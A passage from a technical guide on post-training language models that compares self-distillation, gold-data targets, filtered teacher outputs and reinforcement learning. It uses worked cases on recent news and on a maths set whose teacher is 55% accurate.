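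Test results can also depend on whether the model's reasoning mode is on. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that, with reasoning off, a self-distilled reasoning model scored an average of 2.2 points lower across five mathematics competitions after 60 training steps. With reasoning on, there was no clear change. By step 100, the drop with reasoning off had shrunk to 0.85 points, so testing a single checkpoint can also be misleading.

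If gold targets win on the task but do too much damage elsewhere, a hybrid may help. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, first train a copy of the student on the gold data, then have that copy score the student's own text. The copy's training gives extra weight to tokens that the original model found unlikely:

`weight = (1 − α) + α × (token's loss / average loss in the answer)`

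If α is 0.5 and three tokens have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8, their weights are 0.55, 0.55 and 1.9. A penalty also keeps the copy's probabilities near the original model's. On financial, medical and legal questions, students kept much of the gain from training directly on ground truth, and they averaged about five points higher on three general benchmarks than models trained that way.

### New facts that the teacher does not know

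Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions about last month's events, and neither the teacher nor the student has any information about them. Both will score near zero, and the teacher's answers will be made up. Filtering those answers won't help, because almost none will pass and any that do may be lucky guesses.

When the teacher is often wrong, the content of the targets has to come from ground truth. Correct answers will have high perplexity under the student because they contain facts it hasn't learned yet, so high perplexity is not a reason to avoid them.

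A teacher can still write many questions and answers about an event if its prompt includes an article about it. The accuracy to measure is then the teacher's accuracy with that article in the prompt. For the disaster questions, Shenfeld and colleagues turned about 200,000 tokens of articles into a question set roughly five times that size.

SFT on such questions is the safer default. Self-distillation is worth a pilot if the informed copy can see the whole article as well as the answer, the setup in which it beat SFT on the disaster questions. When the informed copy saw only short answers, students learned very little recent news. Zhu and colleagues conclude that self-distillation suits subjects in which the model already has some ability. The test should include reworded and indirect questions, because a student can memorise an answer without being able to use the fact.

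### Mathematics with bare answers and a 55%-accurate teacher

Another example is a set of 1,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers but no worked solutions. The teacher solves 55% of them, and the student solves 30% before training. Most of the teacher's failures are arithmetic slips, and the failures are not concentrated in any one type of problem.

The reference answers don't show any working, so they are more useful for filtering the teacher's solutions than as targets. The teacher can attempt each problem eight times, and the developer can keep one or two solutions per problem that match the reference answer, so that easy problems don't dominate. Few solutions should match by luck when the answers are numerical. Filtered teacher output is therefore most likely to make the best targets.

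The raw output is still a serious alternative to the filtered output, because its wrong solutions contain many sound steps and cover harder problems. If training on the raw output works nearly as well, the developer could add back to the filtered set some failed attempts at problems the teacher never solved.

The rewritten arm looks weakest. There is no human solution to rewrite, so a model would have to write the reasoning after being given the answer, and training on that kind of text badly damaged one reasoning model. If the budget allows only four arms, this is the one to drop.

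Different results from the checks would change the plan. If the student already solved 50% of the problems, its own passing solutions might be better targets than the teacher's, because they would be in the student's own style. If the teacher failed nearly every geometry problem, it would make sense to pay for written geometry solutions and use the teacher for the rest. If the teacher's failures were mostly invented formulas, there would be little reason to include the raw arm.

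The bare answers can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. This depends on the student already being able to solve some of the problems, and this student solves 30% of them.
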